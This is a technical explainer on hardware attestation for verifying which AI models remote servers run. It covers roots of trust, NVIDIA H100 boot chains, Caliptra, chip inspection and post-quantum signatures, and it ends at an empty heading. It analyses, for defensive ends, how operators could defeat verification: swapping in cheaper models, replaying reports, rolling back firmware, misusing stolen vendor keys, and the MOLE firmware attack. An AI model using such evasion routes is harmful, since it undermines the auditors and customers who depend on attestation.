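# Hardware-Level Verification of AI Workloads: What Firmware Access and Root-of-Trust Inspection Can and Cannot Show

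## What a hardware check is asked to prove

Hardware-level verification of AI workloads uses security features built into computer chips to check which code and AI model a distant machine is running. A workload is the code, model and data a machine is processing. Many server processors and some accelerators (chips built for AI computation, most commonly GPUs) can sign a statement about the software they started with. Engineers call this attestation. Cloud customers, auditors and researchers who study international agreements on AI hope to use it to check what the owners of AI machines tell them.

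In the simplest case, an operator, who holds and runs the machines, says that a server is running model M. A verifier wants to check this claim but cannot enter the building. The verifier can send the server questions and read the answers, which is all the evidence most users of AI services have.

Operators have a reason to exploit this. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, point out that a provider saves memory and computing costs by serving a smaller model than the one it advertises. It can also serve a quantized copy, with the weights (the model's learned numbers) rounded to a coarser scale. Some providers may switch models only to balance load, but the customer still gets something other than M.

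Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in *Real Money, Fake Models*, a study of "shadow APIs", third-party services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where they get it. They identified 17 such services, whose addresses appeared in 187 research papers, and tested 24 endpoints sold by three of them. Their main test was fingerprinting, which compares a model's answers to crafted questions with the answers of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed, and three more differed substantially from the official model. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82 percent through Google's own service and about 37 percent through the shadow services. Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint match is only probabilistic evidence, and that an endpoint that passes this week may serve a different model next week.

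Tests on text also miss a simple form of cheating, which is to serve a quantized copy of the model. In earlier work, classifiers had told different models apart with about 98 percent accuracy. When Cai and colleagues used them to separate a model from its quantized copy, they scored about 50 percent, no better than chance. A provider can also recognize likely test questions and send only those to the real M. Token probabilities, which the model uses to pick each word, allow a stronger test, but many providers do not disclose them. The more recent *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) also rates audits that use outputs alone as having limited robustness. Cai and colleagues suggest trusted execution environments (TEEs) as a way forward, though the provider has to agree to use one. A TEE is a hardware-isolated area whose contents the rest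 of the machine should be unable to read or alter.

### The parts of an AI server

An AI server contains many small computers besides its main processors. NVIDIA lists its DGX B300 server as having eight GPUs and two CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run the operating system. Eight network cards connect the server to the rest of its cluster, and two data-processing cards with their own processors handle storage and management traffic.

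The server also has a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that administrators use to manage the machine remotely. According to NVIDIA's *DGX B300 Firmware Update Guide*, an administrator can use the BMC's network interface to replace firmware without involving the operating system. Firmware is the low-level software that runs on a device's own controllers. NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1* lists 21 entries with their own version numbers, fifteen on the motherboard tray and six on the GPU tray, including the BMC, network cards, solid-state drives and power supplies. Other products divide the parts differently. According to NVIDIA's *Appendix B*, a compute tray for the rack-sized GB300 system has four GPUs, two CPUs, a BMC and a TPM, which is a security chip that stores keys and measurements.

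Each GPU also has controllers inside it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes three in NVIDIA's H100. One checks NVIDIA's signature on certain firmware before starting it, another manages the GPU's resources, and a third appears to produce the attestation report. NVIDIA has published little about these parts, so Gu and colleagues inferred their roles from patents and from traffic between the drivers and the chip.

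A verifier has to decide which of these parts matter. The trusted computing base is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold, so what it includes depends on the claim. A power supply's firmware probably has no bearing on which model ran. A BMC that can rewrite other components' firmware is harder to dismiss, unless those components can detect the change themselves. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), a reference document on attestation from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), calls a machine of this sort a composite device and says a verifier must appraise all of its sub-units before judging the whole.

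### Hashes, signatures, certificates and nonces

Attestation uses four tools from cryptography.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and a good hash function makes it infeasible to find two files with the same one. In attestation, the hash of code, data or configuration is called a measurement. A verifier who knows the correct measurement can recognize the file without seeing it, but cannot learn from the hash what an unfamiliar file does.

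A digital signature ties a message to a key. The signer computes the signature from the message and a private key, and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check the signature against the message, and the check fails if someone has altered the message. A valid signature shows which key the signer used, but not whether the message is true.

A certificate is a signed statement about who owns a public key. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) describes the usual arrangement for hardware, in which a device has a unique key pair built in and its vendor issues a certificate for the public key. The verifier needs to know only the vendor's public key in advance, rather than the key of every chip the vendor has sold.

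A nonce is a random number used only once. The verifier picks it and sends it to the machine, which includes it in the signed report. The IETF's *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026) explains that the nonce lets the verifier determine that the evidence belongs to the current exchange. Without one, an operator could save a report from a day when the server was running the right software and present it later.

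A basic check goes as follows:

- The verifier sends a nonce.
- The chip signs its measurements and the nonce with a key that the hardware protects.
- The operator passes on the signed report and the certificate.
- The verifier checks the certificate, the signature and the nonce, and compares the measurements with reference values, which are published known-good measurements.

The result of a hardware check should affect what happens next. The Trusted Computing Group warns that attestation does nothing for security if the results go into a log that nobody reads. In one use that Birkholz and colleagues describe, a company ships its model encrypted and releases the decryption key only to a device that passes the check.

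### Claims that are easy to confuse

A successful check is direct evidence only that a vendor-certified key signed these measurements together with this nonce. People tend to describe the result more broadly. They may mean any of at least seven different claims, and each can be true while something the verifier cares about is still wrong.

| Claim | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|
| This is a genuine chip. | It may be running old or altered firmware. |
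| It booted this firmware. | The firmware may have flaws, and any software may have started after it. |
| It loaded this software. | The software may be able to run many different models. |
| It ran this model. | The answer the customer received may come from another machine. |
| This output came from that model. | The operator may be running other models for other purposes. |
| Nothing else ran. | The one model that ran may be unsafe. |
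| The model behaves well. | Measurements cannot settle this. Someone has to test the model. |

Proof that a server ran model M does not show that a particular output came from M. A provider could keep a real copy of M to answer suspected test questions and pass an attestation check on that server without forging anything, while serving its paying customers answers from a cheaper model.

No single machine's report can establish that "nothing else ran" across a whole company. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) therefore treat this as a separate task in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. In their framework, a verifier first checks that declarations of AI chip use are accurate and that the declared uses follow the rules, then looks for undeclared uses in both known and hidden computing clusters.

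A declaration can be accurate even if the training it describes breaks the rules. For example, an operator can honestly declare training data that contains prohibited biological sequences. Hardware evidence can still help people judge behavior indirectly, by helping to show which model is in service. If an evaluator has tested a model and found it acceptable, that result is useful only to people who know that the same model is in service.

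### The argument in seven premises

The strongest conclusion a verifier might want to draw from signed reports is that the operator is running M as claimed and doing no other relevant work. That conclusion follows only if seven premises all hold.

1. The signing key belongs to a genuine chip. The usual evidence is the manufacturer's certificate, so the verifier depends on the manufacturer's honesty and on its care with keys.
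2. The report is fresh and matches known-good values. A replayed report breaks this step, and so does an outdated list of reference values.
3. The known-good firmware is itself sound. A match shows that the chip has the published version, along with any flaws in it.
4. The checked state lasts while the workload runs. In the account given by *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the hardware signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch. A server may then run for weeks.
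5. The checked software really runs the named model. One program can load many different sets of weights.
6. The report comes from the machine doing the work, and its holder has not tampered with it. Otherwise an operator could keep one honest server to answer every challenge.
7. No relevant work runs elsewhere. A machine that sends no report does not appear in the verifier's records.

If one premise fails, the conclusion loses its support, although the operator may still be telling the truth. A verifier who is 95 percent sure of each of the seven premises, and who treats them as independent, should be only about 70 percent sure that all of them hold. Even that figure is too high if the operator is deliberately cheating, because a cheat can choose which premise to attack. Baker and colleagues say that, in their own framework, an operator who wants to hide a violation will target the step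 where detection is least likely, so that step roughly sets the strength of the whole scheme.

Technical accounts of attestation tend to focus on the early premises. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), a proposal for checking AI systems that help assess funding applications, says the strength of attestation evidence depends on the quality of the TEE, the freshness of the reference values and trust in the hardware vendor's attestation infrastructure. These factors matter, but they do not bear on whether the operator has a second data center.

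Not every verifier needs the full argument. Someone who only wants to know where one answer came from can ignore the operator's other machines.

### Who is checking, and against whom

The first kind of verifier is a cloud customer who rents a machine and runs their own software on it. The adversary is the host, for example a dishonest administrator at the cloud company. In Gu and colleagues' threat model for NVIDIA's GPUs, this adversary can control the host's operating system and boot firmware and tamper with traffic between CPU and GPU. The adversary can also reach the GPU through the BMC, load different firmware onto the GPU, or physically remove it. The threat model does not cover the host switching the machine off, which it can always do, or someone opening the chip package and probing the circuits inside.

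Chip vendors designed confidential computing, the commercial use of TEEs, for a customer who chooses the software, knows what its measurement should be, and wants protection from the hardware's owner. The buyer in the opening case is in a weaker position because the operator both owns the hardware and chooses the software. This buyer needs proof of what the operator is doing with its own machine, rather than a way to keep the operator out.

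An auditor of an AI developer has the same difficulty on a larger scale. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest is an audit lasting a few weeks, done mostly through the same kind of interface that customers use, with limited non-public information. The highest is continuous verification designed to detect active deception, with a full understanding of the company's computing hardware. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that this level includes hardware attestation, short-notice inspections and destructive testing of sample chips, and that its proposers do not yet consider it feasible.

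Ansari expects a commercial adversary to attack mostly through software, for instance by changing firmware where secure boot (a start-up process that refuses firmware without a valid signature) is weak. Better-funded groups outside government could also use commercially available equipment to extract secrets from a chip's power use or to disturb its voltage at a critical moment. An auditor has some advantages over a remote customer, because a company that has agreed to an audit can be required to share its records and admit inspectors to its facilities.

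The third kind of verifier is a state that wants to check another state's compliance with an agreement on AI. Its adversary may have a semiconductor laboratory, physical possession of every chip and influence over the companies that make them. The Trusted Computing Group concedes that an opaque software hash means nothing if a government can compel a cloud provider to install a compromised version of the software.

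Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough for this purpose, though they allow that existing features might be good enough. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. A root of trust is the hardware and fixed code that every later check relies on. Manufacturers usually cannot repair hardware flaws after production, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100 GPUs, roughly NVIDIA's data center shipments for 2023, would cost about $120 billion.

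Ansari sets a lower standard. A state laboratory can edit or probe individual chips but could not plausibly afford to do so to thousands of them, so it may be enough that tampering leaves evidence for inspectors to find. Ansari considers a backdoor inserted during design or manufacturing the more serious threat, since it would spread to an entire production run. The argument from scale is reasonable for attacks that must be repeated on every chip, but it is weaker for the theft of a signing key, because one stolen key can sign any number of false reports until the verifier starts rejecting it.

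## The root of trust: how a chip vouches for its firmware, and how far the root can be inspected

The argument's first premise is that the key behind a signed report belongs to a genuine chip. A verifier cannot examine the key, because a well-designed chip never releases it, so the verifier relies on the chip's root of trust. The root starts first, so no earlier component checks it, and a fault in it puts every later report from the chip in doubt.

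CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the specification of an open-source root of trust for data center chips, describes several distinct functions of a root. A root of trust for measurement records which firmware the chip starts. A root of trust for identity holds the secret that distinguishes one chip from another. Other roots authenticate firmware updates or restore damaged firmware. Attestation depends mostly on measurement and identity.

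### Secure boot, measured boot and rollback

To check signatures during secure boot, a chip needs a reliable way to recognize the vendor's public key. In Caliptra, the factory stores a hash of the vendor's public keys in fuses, circuit elements that can change state only once. The fixed boot code checks the key supplied with the firmware against this hash, then uses the key to check the signature. If either check fails, the firmware does not start.

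Measured boot keeps a record instead. Each stage hashes the next stage before starting it and stores the hash where later firmware cannot erase it. This does not stop any firmware from running, but it lets a verifier find out afterwards what ran.

The difference between secure boot and measured boot matters when firmware is correctly signed but out of date. Suppose a vendor finds a serious flaw in version 5 of its firmware and releases version 6. The signature on version 5 stays valid, because it covers only the contents of the file. An operator who wants to exploit the flaw can reinstall version 5, and a simple secure boot will accept it. Measured boot will run it too, but the signed report will contain version 5's hash, and a verifier with an up-to-date list will notice.

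Rollback protection lets the chip reject the old version. The vendor puts a security version number in the signed part of the firmware, and the chip keeps a counter in fuses. Caliptra rejects firmware whose number is below the counter, even if the signature is valid. Nobody can lower the counter, because a blown fuse can't be restored. The number of fuses is limited. CHIPS Alliance requires each counter to reach at least 64 and expects vendors to raise it sparingly. A vendor that fixes a flaw without raising the number leaves the flawed version usable. Vendors can also turn the protection off and manage old versions another way, and Caliptra includes that setting in its measurements so a verifier can see it.

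If a device updates its firmware without restarting, a measurement of the current firmware doesn't show which versions ran earlier. In an example from the specification, a device moves from version A to version B, which has a known flaw, and then to version C, all without restarting. The measurement shows only C, although B may have done damage while it ran. Caliptra therefore also keeps a cumulative measurement. At each update, it hashes the old cumulative value together with the new firmware's hash, and the result replaces the old value. A verifier with a log of the updates can repeat the calculation and check whether the result matches. Version B could not remove itself from the cumulative measurement, though it could tamper with some other stored measurements.

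### The boot chain in NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs

NVIDIA's H100 belongs to its Hopper generation, the first to offer confidential computing on a GPU. Gu and colleagues reconstructed its start-up sequence from a forum post by an NVIDIA engineer, the open-source parts of the driver, and certificates that they extracted from the GPU and driver. Their account runs as follows:

1. Some servers have a separate root-of-trust chip outside the GPU, Microchip's CEC1736. It checks the firmware of the GPU's Foundation Security Processor (FSP). Fixed boot code inside the FSP checks the same firmware again.
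2. The GPU's driver, which runs on the CPU, places two firmware images in unprotected memory. Both are for the GPU System Processor (GSP), the controller that manages the GPU's resources. The driver tells the FSP where to find the first image and supplies its hash, public key and signature.
3. The FSP copies the first image and checks its signature. If the signature is valid, the image can start running.
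4. The first image copies the second into the GPU's memory, checks it and starts it.
5. The GSP starts the Secure Processor (SEC2), which handles several of the confidential computing functions.

The driver can safely deliver the firmware through unprotected memory as long as the FSP checks the copy that will run. Otherwise someone could swap the image after the FSP checks it and before it runs.

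The evidence for the last step is weaker. It comes from the engineer's post, and Gu and colleagues could not observe the step because it happens inside the GPU. The order has also started to change. The driver code suggests that in Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, SEC2 can start the GSP. A verifier therefore cannot assume that an analysis of one generation applies to the next.

Each GPU has a unique device identity key burned into its fuses at manufacture, and NVIDIA issues a certificate for that key. The GPU signs its reports with a separate attestation key, which it derives from a fused secret and measurements of certain firmware. It uses the identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key.

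Gu and colleagues' account is not entirely clear about which processor handles attestation. One passage says that only SEC2 can access the identity key, but another ties the key's certificate to the GSP's boot code. NVIDIA said in a conference talk that the FSP handles attestation, while its patents assign the job to SEC2. Gu and colleagues consider the difference unimportant for security, since both processors are inside the trusted boundary. But anyone who wants to review the code needs to know which processor's code to ask for.

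### Why changed firmware gets a different key

NVIDIA has not published how it derives the attestation key, but the Caliptra specification describes a similar method in detail. That method uses HMAC, a standard function that combines a secret with other data. Nobody can compute the result without the secret, and changing any of the data changes the result.

Let c₀ be a secret that the chip derives from its fused secret, F₁ the first stage of replaceable firmware, and F₂ the firmware that runs after it. In simplified form, the chip computes:

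- c₁ = HMAC(c₀, hash of F₁ and the chip's security state)
- c₂ = HMAC(c₁, hash of F₂)

It then generates one key pair from c₁ and another from c₂. If someone changes a single bit of F₁, its hash changes, and so do c₁, c₂ and both key pairs. The security state includes whether the chip's debugging functions are open, so a chip in debugging mode also gets different keys.

Altered firmware cannot calculate the genuine version's keys, because it never receives the previous stage's own secret. The fixed boot code gives F₁ the value c₁, and F₁ passes on c₂ but withholds c₁. Each stage also signs a certificate that covers the next stage's key and lists that stage's measurements. A legitimate update also changes the keys, and the new certificate lets the verifier see which version is running.

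This arrangement doesn't detect an attacker who takes over approved firmware after it has started, because the approved key is already in place. It also doesn't detect a backdoor in the fixed boot code that performs the first calculation, because nothing measures that code. Such a backdoor could supply the hash of the genuine firmware while starting different code, and the resulting key and certificate would look correct.

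### A GPU without such a chain

Some GPUs have no comparable chain. *FAARM* (Hasan, 2025) describes this gap in Arm's Mali GPUs, which are common in phones. A microcontroller inside the GPU schedules work and has access to protected memory. The operating system's driver loads the microcontroller's firmware from an ordinary file without checking its signature or version.

An attack called MOLE exploited this gap. The TEE designs for these GPUs had isolated the memory but assumed that the microcontroller's firmware was genuine. By replacing that firmware, an attacker could copy data out of protected memory at more than 40 megabytes per second and alter the results of AI models. The attacker first needed control of the operating system's kernel, a compromise that a TEE is supposed to withstand.

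On Hopper, too, the driver supplies firmware, but a processor that the driver does not control checks it. A Mali GPU without that check gives a verifier little evidence of which firmware it loaded, because the only software that can report this could also have replaced the firmware.

Hasan proposes moving the check to the secure monitor, the most privileged software on an Arm processor. The monitor would verify the vendor's signature, reject old versions and lock the firmware's memory before the GPU could use the firmware. In a software emulation, this blocked altered firmware and took 1.34 milliseconds on average. Hasan did not test it on a physical GPU, so the timing is only a rough guide. The proposal relies on a sound monitor and stored key, which makes them the new root of trust.

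### Checking certificates

The certificate chain is the easiest part of the root to inspect. Gu and colleagues found five certificates in the H100's chain. The GPU supplies the two for its attestation key and identity key, and the driver supplies the other three, ending with NVIDIA's root certificate. A verifier discards the root certificate it receives and uses its own copy, since a compromised driver could have supplied a false one. It then checks each signature and queries an NVIDIA server for revoked certificates.

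Revocation helps only after someone discovers a problem. It is also the main way to remove a stolen identity, because device certificates may never expire in practice. CHIPS Alliance sets the expiry date of Caliptra's factory certificate at the end of the year 9999.

A valid certificate shows that the vendor's system certified a key, but not how many copies of the secret behind the key exist. In Caliptra, the chip can generate this secret internally, outside equipment can supply it, or the factory can combine the two. If outside equipment supplies the whole secret, someone could keep a copy or put the same secret in several chips, and the certificate would look the same. CHIPS Alliance tells vendors to consider these threats but leaves the security of factory operations outside its specification.

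Caliptra gives buyers some protection against a secret stolen before delivery. A chip's owner can burn more random data into spare fuses, and the chip then derives a new identity that the thief cannot reproduce. This helps a cloud company that distrusts its supply chain, but it does less for an outside verifier who distrusts the cloud company, unless the verifier can watch the chip create the new identity. Theft by someone who holds the running machine is a separate problem, and harder for the verifier to rule out.

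The vendor's keys are a more serious weakness, and the consequences depend on which key someone misuses. A person with the firmware-signing key could sign malicious firmware that secure boot would accept. Measured boot would still record an unfamiliar hash, so a careful verifier could catch it unless the vendor's published list included the same hash. A person with the key that certifies devices could generate a new key on an ordinary computer and certify it as belonging to a genuine GPU. They could then sign whatever measurements the verifier expected, and no check of the certificates or measurements would reveal the forgery.

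### Reading the boot code and the design

Inspecting the boot code would address the separate risk that the first checks do not work as described. Google researchers found such a fault, CVE-2024-56161, in AMD processors, which could accept microcode (the processor's lowest-level updatable instructions) that AMD had not signed. AMD has since issued fixes.

Outsiders can do little of this inspection on NVIDIA's GPUs. The company has published the source code of its kernel driver and attestation tools, but according to Gu and colleagues, most other parts involved in confidential computing are inside the GPU or available only as compiled programs.

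NVIDIA could let independent experts read the code under a confidentiality agreement. They might find a mistake in a signature check or an undocumented way to enable debugging functions, but they might miss a subtle flaw. They would also need evidence that the code they read is the code in the chip. If the firmware comes as a file, a reviewer can compile the source and compare the result's hash with the file's. Boot code built into the silicon is harder to compare because the reviewer first needs a trustworthy copy from the chip.

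Anyone can read an open design. The Caliptra project publishes both its firmware and the hardware description from which engineers produce the circuit. The announcement of version 2.1 (CHIPS Alliance, 2025) lists Microsoft, Google, NVIDIA and AMD as partners. OpenTitan is another open-source root of trust. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) suggest both as starting points for a processor that could verify how AI chips are used. They would also like companies to publish their existing designs, including that of NVIDIA's GSP.

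Caliptra's published design covers only part of the chip. A company that uses Caliptra must integrate it into a larger chip, and the specification excludes that integration, the physical layout and testing after manufacture. The rest of the chip may be closed, yet it supplies some of the measurements that Caliptra signs. CHIPS Alliance lists false measurements from the surrounding chip as a threat but gives no mitigation in its table. A verifier who has read all of Caliptra's code would still have to trust the early boot code of the chip around it.

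### Examining the silicon

A laboratory can check whether a chip matches its design by taking the chip apart. Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2022) tried this on four chips in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*. One team made small changes to the chips' digital layouts to stand in for malicious circuits, and another tried to find every difference between the layouts and the manufactured chips. According to All About Circuits, the researchers prepared the chips mechanically and chemically and took thousands of electron microscope images of their lowest layers. Those layers contained several hundred thousand standard cells, the small blocks that perform logical operations.

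The chips were made with 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometer processes. Current AI chips have much finer features and far more of them, so a full comparison would take more work and better equipment. A laboratory might examine only the root of trust, which is a small part of the chip. CHIPS Alliance expects Caliptra to occupy less than one square millimeter. But examining only that area would leave out the connections and neighboring circuits through which someone could influence the root of trust.

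The comparison can find changes added at the factory only if the original layout can be trusted. If the designer put a backdoor in the layout, the chip and the layout will match. According to an abstract in IACR (2022), the well-understood techniques catch only malicious changes that visibly alter the layout, so a change to the material that leaves the shapes unchanged could escape them. Imaging also cannot reveal whether the factory kept a copy of a chip's secret.

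*Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (2025) describes an exercise in preventing tampering at the design stage. Four teams, with 23 chip designers in total, tried to make layouts resistant to later changes, while three specialists looked for ways to add malicious logic. A layout with less room for additions makes it harder for the factory to insert such logic, but the buyer still has to trust the designer.

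Taking a chip apart destroys it, so inspectors can examine only a sample and must draw conclusions about the rest. If a share p of the chips carries a malicious change and the laboratory always recognizes it, examining n randomly chosen chips finds at least one altered chip with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If the change affects the whole production run, a single chip is enough. If it affects 1 percent of chips, a sample of 100 has a 63 percent chance of including one, and about 300 are needed for a 95 percent chance. Baker and colleagues' replacement estimate implies a price of about $30,000 per H100, so 300 chips would cost about $9 million, plus the laboratory work, which a state could afford.

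Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to detect a backdoor in an entire production run, the threat that most concerned Ansari, provided the laboratory has a layout known to be free of the backdoor and can recognize the change. It works badly against an operator who alters only a few chips. If 10 chips in 100,000 were altered, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them only about 3 percent of the time.

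### Why a rival state may refuse one vendor's root

A commercial customer may accept NVIDIA's word for much of this, since NVIDIA has little reason to help a cloud company deceive its customers. A state checking a rival has less reason to accept it. NVIDIA signs the GPU's firmware, certifies the GPU's identity, runs the revocation service and publishes the reference values, so a government that could secretly compel the company could obtain false reports that pass every cryptographic check. The United States would have the same objection to accelerators from a Chinese vendor.

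Petrie and colleagues argue that rival states would need a design fully open to audit. They accept that early systems would not be entirely trustworthy, partly because the chips would have been made in factories without international scrutiny. They suggest using these systems temporarily while experts from each side review the design documents and source code, question any choice that looks suspicious, and take apart sample components to compare them with the documents. Later components would come from separate, monitored production facilities.

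Caliptra would meet only part of this need. According to CHIPS Alliance's presentation *Caliptra* (2025), anyone can contribute to the project, use the design and attend its meetings, but major technical decisions require a three-quarters vote of a committee made up of the founding companies, AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, all of which are American. Another state could copy the design and develop its own version, but then each side would have to inspect the other's chips. An open design makes that inspection easier because both sides can compare the chips with the same plans.

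Changes of this kind have to start early. In the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which aims to protect AI systems from the most capable states, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) call for a root of trust built into each accelerator, with its own identity and attestation. They warn that such features take years to develop and that AI companies must approach chip vendors while the architecture is still under discussion. A government that waits until an agreement is close will probably have to work with the chips already installed.

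### When the cryptography itself ages

All of these checks assume that nobody can produce a valid signature without the private key. Software companies can replace a weak signature algorithm with an update, but a chip's algorithm may be fixed in its boot code. Revoking a key would not help then, because the replacement key would use the same algorithm. A chip could generate a new kind of key, but it would normally use its old identity key to prove where the new one came from, and anyone who could forge the old key's signatures could forge that proof.

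The US National Security Agency (NSA) issued guidance for the operators and vendors of national security systems on December 2, 2026. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) reports that the agency warned that the algorithms in firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust may be difficult to update during a device's lifetime. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, the NSA told operators to prioritize quantum-resistant (or post-quantum) versions of these signatures and roots of trust, which are designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers, and to plan for replacing hardware where necessary.

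Later that week, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods, and nothing they published indicates that the signatures used in attestation have these weaknesses. They said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public. The findings do not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency, and both companies are moving their own systems to those standards sooner than planned.

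Equipment lifetime matters to a verifier because a server bought now may run for years, and its owner may be unable to change the algorithm that the server's identity depends on.

To protect against quantum attacks, Caliptra 2.1 puts two signatures on each certificate the device issues. One uses conventional elliptic-curve cryptography, and the other uses ML-DSA-87, a post-quantum algorithm. The NSA requires ML-DSA-87 for signatures at all classification levels, according to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*. A forger has to break both methods if the verifier requires both signatures, but only the weaker one if the verifier accepts either.

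Researchers are also looking for weaknesses in the newer algorithms. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme not yet used in production systems. In late November, the company disclosed results on structured lattices, the mathematics behind ML-DSA. iTnews reports that an independent panel of cryptographers judged that the attack falls far short of compromising the current standards and urged organizations to keep migrating to them. These results are a good reason to combine signature methods that rely on unrelated mathematics. For firmware, Caliptra lets vendors pair the elliptic-curve signature with a hash-based one, which does not depend on lattices.

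Government purchasing rules may push vendors to adopt these protections. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems*, new commercial equipment for US national security systems must support quantum-resistant algorithms from 2027, and older systems that cannot run them are due to be removed by 2030. This policy sets no such deadline for commercial AI clusters outside those systems, so verifiers may have to work with older roots of trust there for longer.

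Old reports are also at risk, because anyone who later breaks the signature algorithm could forge a report that appears to predate the break. An auditor who expects to need the evidence in ten years should save a copy the day it arrives, with a separate record of the date, so that no one can later replace it with a forgery.

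## The attestation report: what is measured, signed and compared

A genuine chip can validly sign a report of outdated or altered firmware, so the argument needs its second premise, that the report is fresh and its measurements match known-good values. Whether that premise holds depends partly on the chip and partly on whoever publishes the known-good values and runs the comparison. NVIDIA publishes the values for its own GPUs and offers to run the comparison.

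### Who does what in an exchange

The IETF's attestation architecture, as Birkholz and colleagues describe it, defines several roles. An attester is a device that produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises the evidence, and a relying party uses the verdict to decide, for example, whether to send the device a secret. The verifier also needs information from outside the device. An endorser vouches for the device's ability to produce reliable evidence, for example by certifying its signing key, and a reference value provider publishes the measurements to expect. The manufacturer typically fills both roles.

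One organization can be both verifier and relying party, as when an auditor runs the comparison and acts on the result. If the auditor instead sends the evidence to a chip vendor's online checking service, the service appraises the evidence, but the auditor still has to decide what to believe about the operator. The auditor then depends on the company running the service as well as on the chip.

The verdict can reach the relying party by two routes. In the background-check model, the device sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the checking service and gets the verdict back. In the passport model, the device sends its evidence to the service and receives a signed verdict, which the operator can show to many parties. But a party that did not choose the nonce has to judge the verdict's age from the dates in it, and may never see the measurements behind it.

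### One exchange with an NVIDIA H100

Gu and colleagues traced an exchange by intercepting calls in NVIDIA's driver and attestation tools. They assigned one H100 to a confidential virtual machine, which is a whole virtual machine that runs inside the CPU's TEE. Checking software inside that virtual machine carries out the exchange:

1. The software obtains a nonce, which a remote verifier can supply.
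2. It collects the chain of five certificates, replaces the root with its own copy and checks the signatures.
3. It asks NVIDIA's revocation service whether each certificate is still good. These queries can carry a nonce of their own, so that nobody can replay an answer from before a revocation.
4. It requests the report. The GPU returns 64 measurement records, signed with its attestation key. Each record has a field for the type of measurement, a field for its size, and the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. A separate block of data identifies the driver version and the version of the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the GPU board.
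5. It checks the signature, and checks that the nonce in the report is the one it sent.
6. It uses the two version numbers to download two reference files from NVIDIA, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS. NVIDIA calls them reference integrity manifests. Each has its own signature and certificate chain, which the software also checks.
7. It combines the allowed values from both files into a list and compares the report's measurements with it.
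8. If every check succeeds, it reports success, and the user can switch the GPU into its ready state.

The nonce shows that the report is fresh, but it gives no evidence about what happens afterward. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes the exchange as typically happening once, at startup, although a verifier can request it again at any time.

Gu and colleagues leave the last step to the user, which works well for a cloud customer who wants to avoid a bad machine. If the operator is the user, a failed check changes little unless someone withholds something the operator needs. *Seamless Attestation of Intel® TDX and NVIDIA H100 TEEs* (Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues), an early joint account by Intel and NVIDIA, describes such an arrangement for training. The application exits unless both the CPU and the GPU pass and a key broker releases the decryption keys.

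### One record that does not match

Suppose a report includes the following four records among its 64. The values are invented, and real ones are much longer.

| Record | Reference file | Allowed values | Reported value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | VBIOS | 7c1e | 7c1e | Match |
| 2 | VBIOS | 04ab or 91f3 | 91f3 | Match |
| 3 | Driver | d52e | d52e | Match |
| 4 | Driver | 3b90 | e8c7 | Mismatch |

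The GPU fails, even if the other 63 records match. The two values for record 4 are hashes, so they don't show how much has changed. The record's number may not help much either, because NVIDIA's reference files for GPUs give the records generic numbered names. NVIDIA is more open about some of its other products. For the ConnectX-8 network card, NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists record 1 as the firmware version, record 2 as a hash of the firmware and record 3 as a hash of the card's platform configuration.

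The verdict may contain even less detail than the comparison produced. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, version 1 of the verdict format for the company's online service includes a list of mismatched records, while version 3 includes only success or failure for the measurements as a whole. A verifier who wants to investigate a failure should therefore keep the report itself.

A mismatch can have causes other than tampering. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists four possible causes: incorrect settings, an altered device, altered software, or harmful activity. In one known case, a repair caused the mismatch. Some Hopper GPUs can permanently disable a faulty memory channel by burning fuses, which changes the measurements. According to NVIDIA, drivers older than version 550.127.05 did not recognize this change as legitimate, so a working, repaired GPU could fail attestation. Newer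 drivers handle the change correctly.

This gives a dishonest operator a plausible excuse for a failed check, but the verifier can test the excuse by asking the operator to update the driver and run the check again. NVIDIA generally advises users to reset the device, reload the driver and repeat the check, and to stop using the machine and tell its owner if the check still fails. That suits a customer who rents a GPU, but an auditor who is suspicious of the owner needs a different procedure, agreed in advance, for deciding what a repeated failure means.

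### What the GPU's report covers

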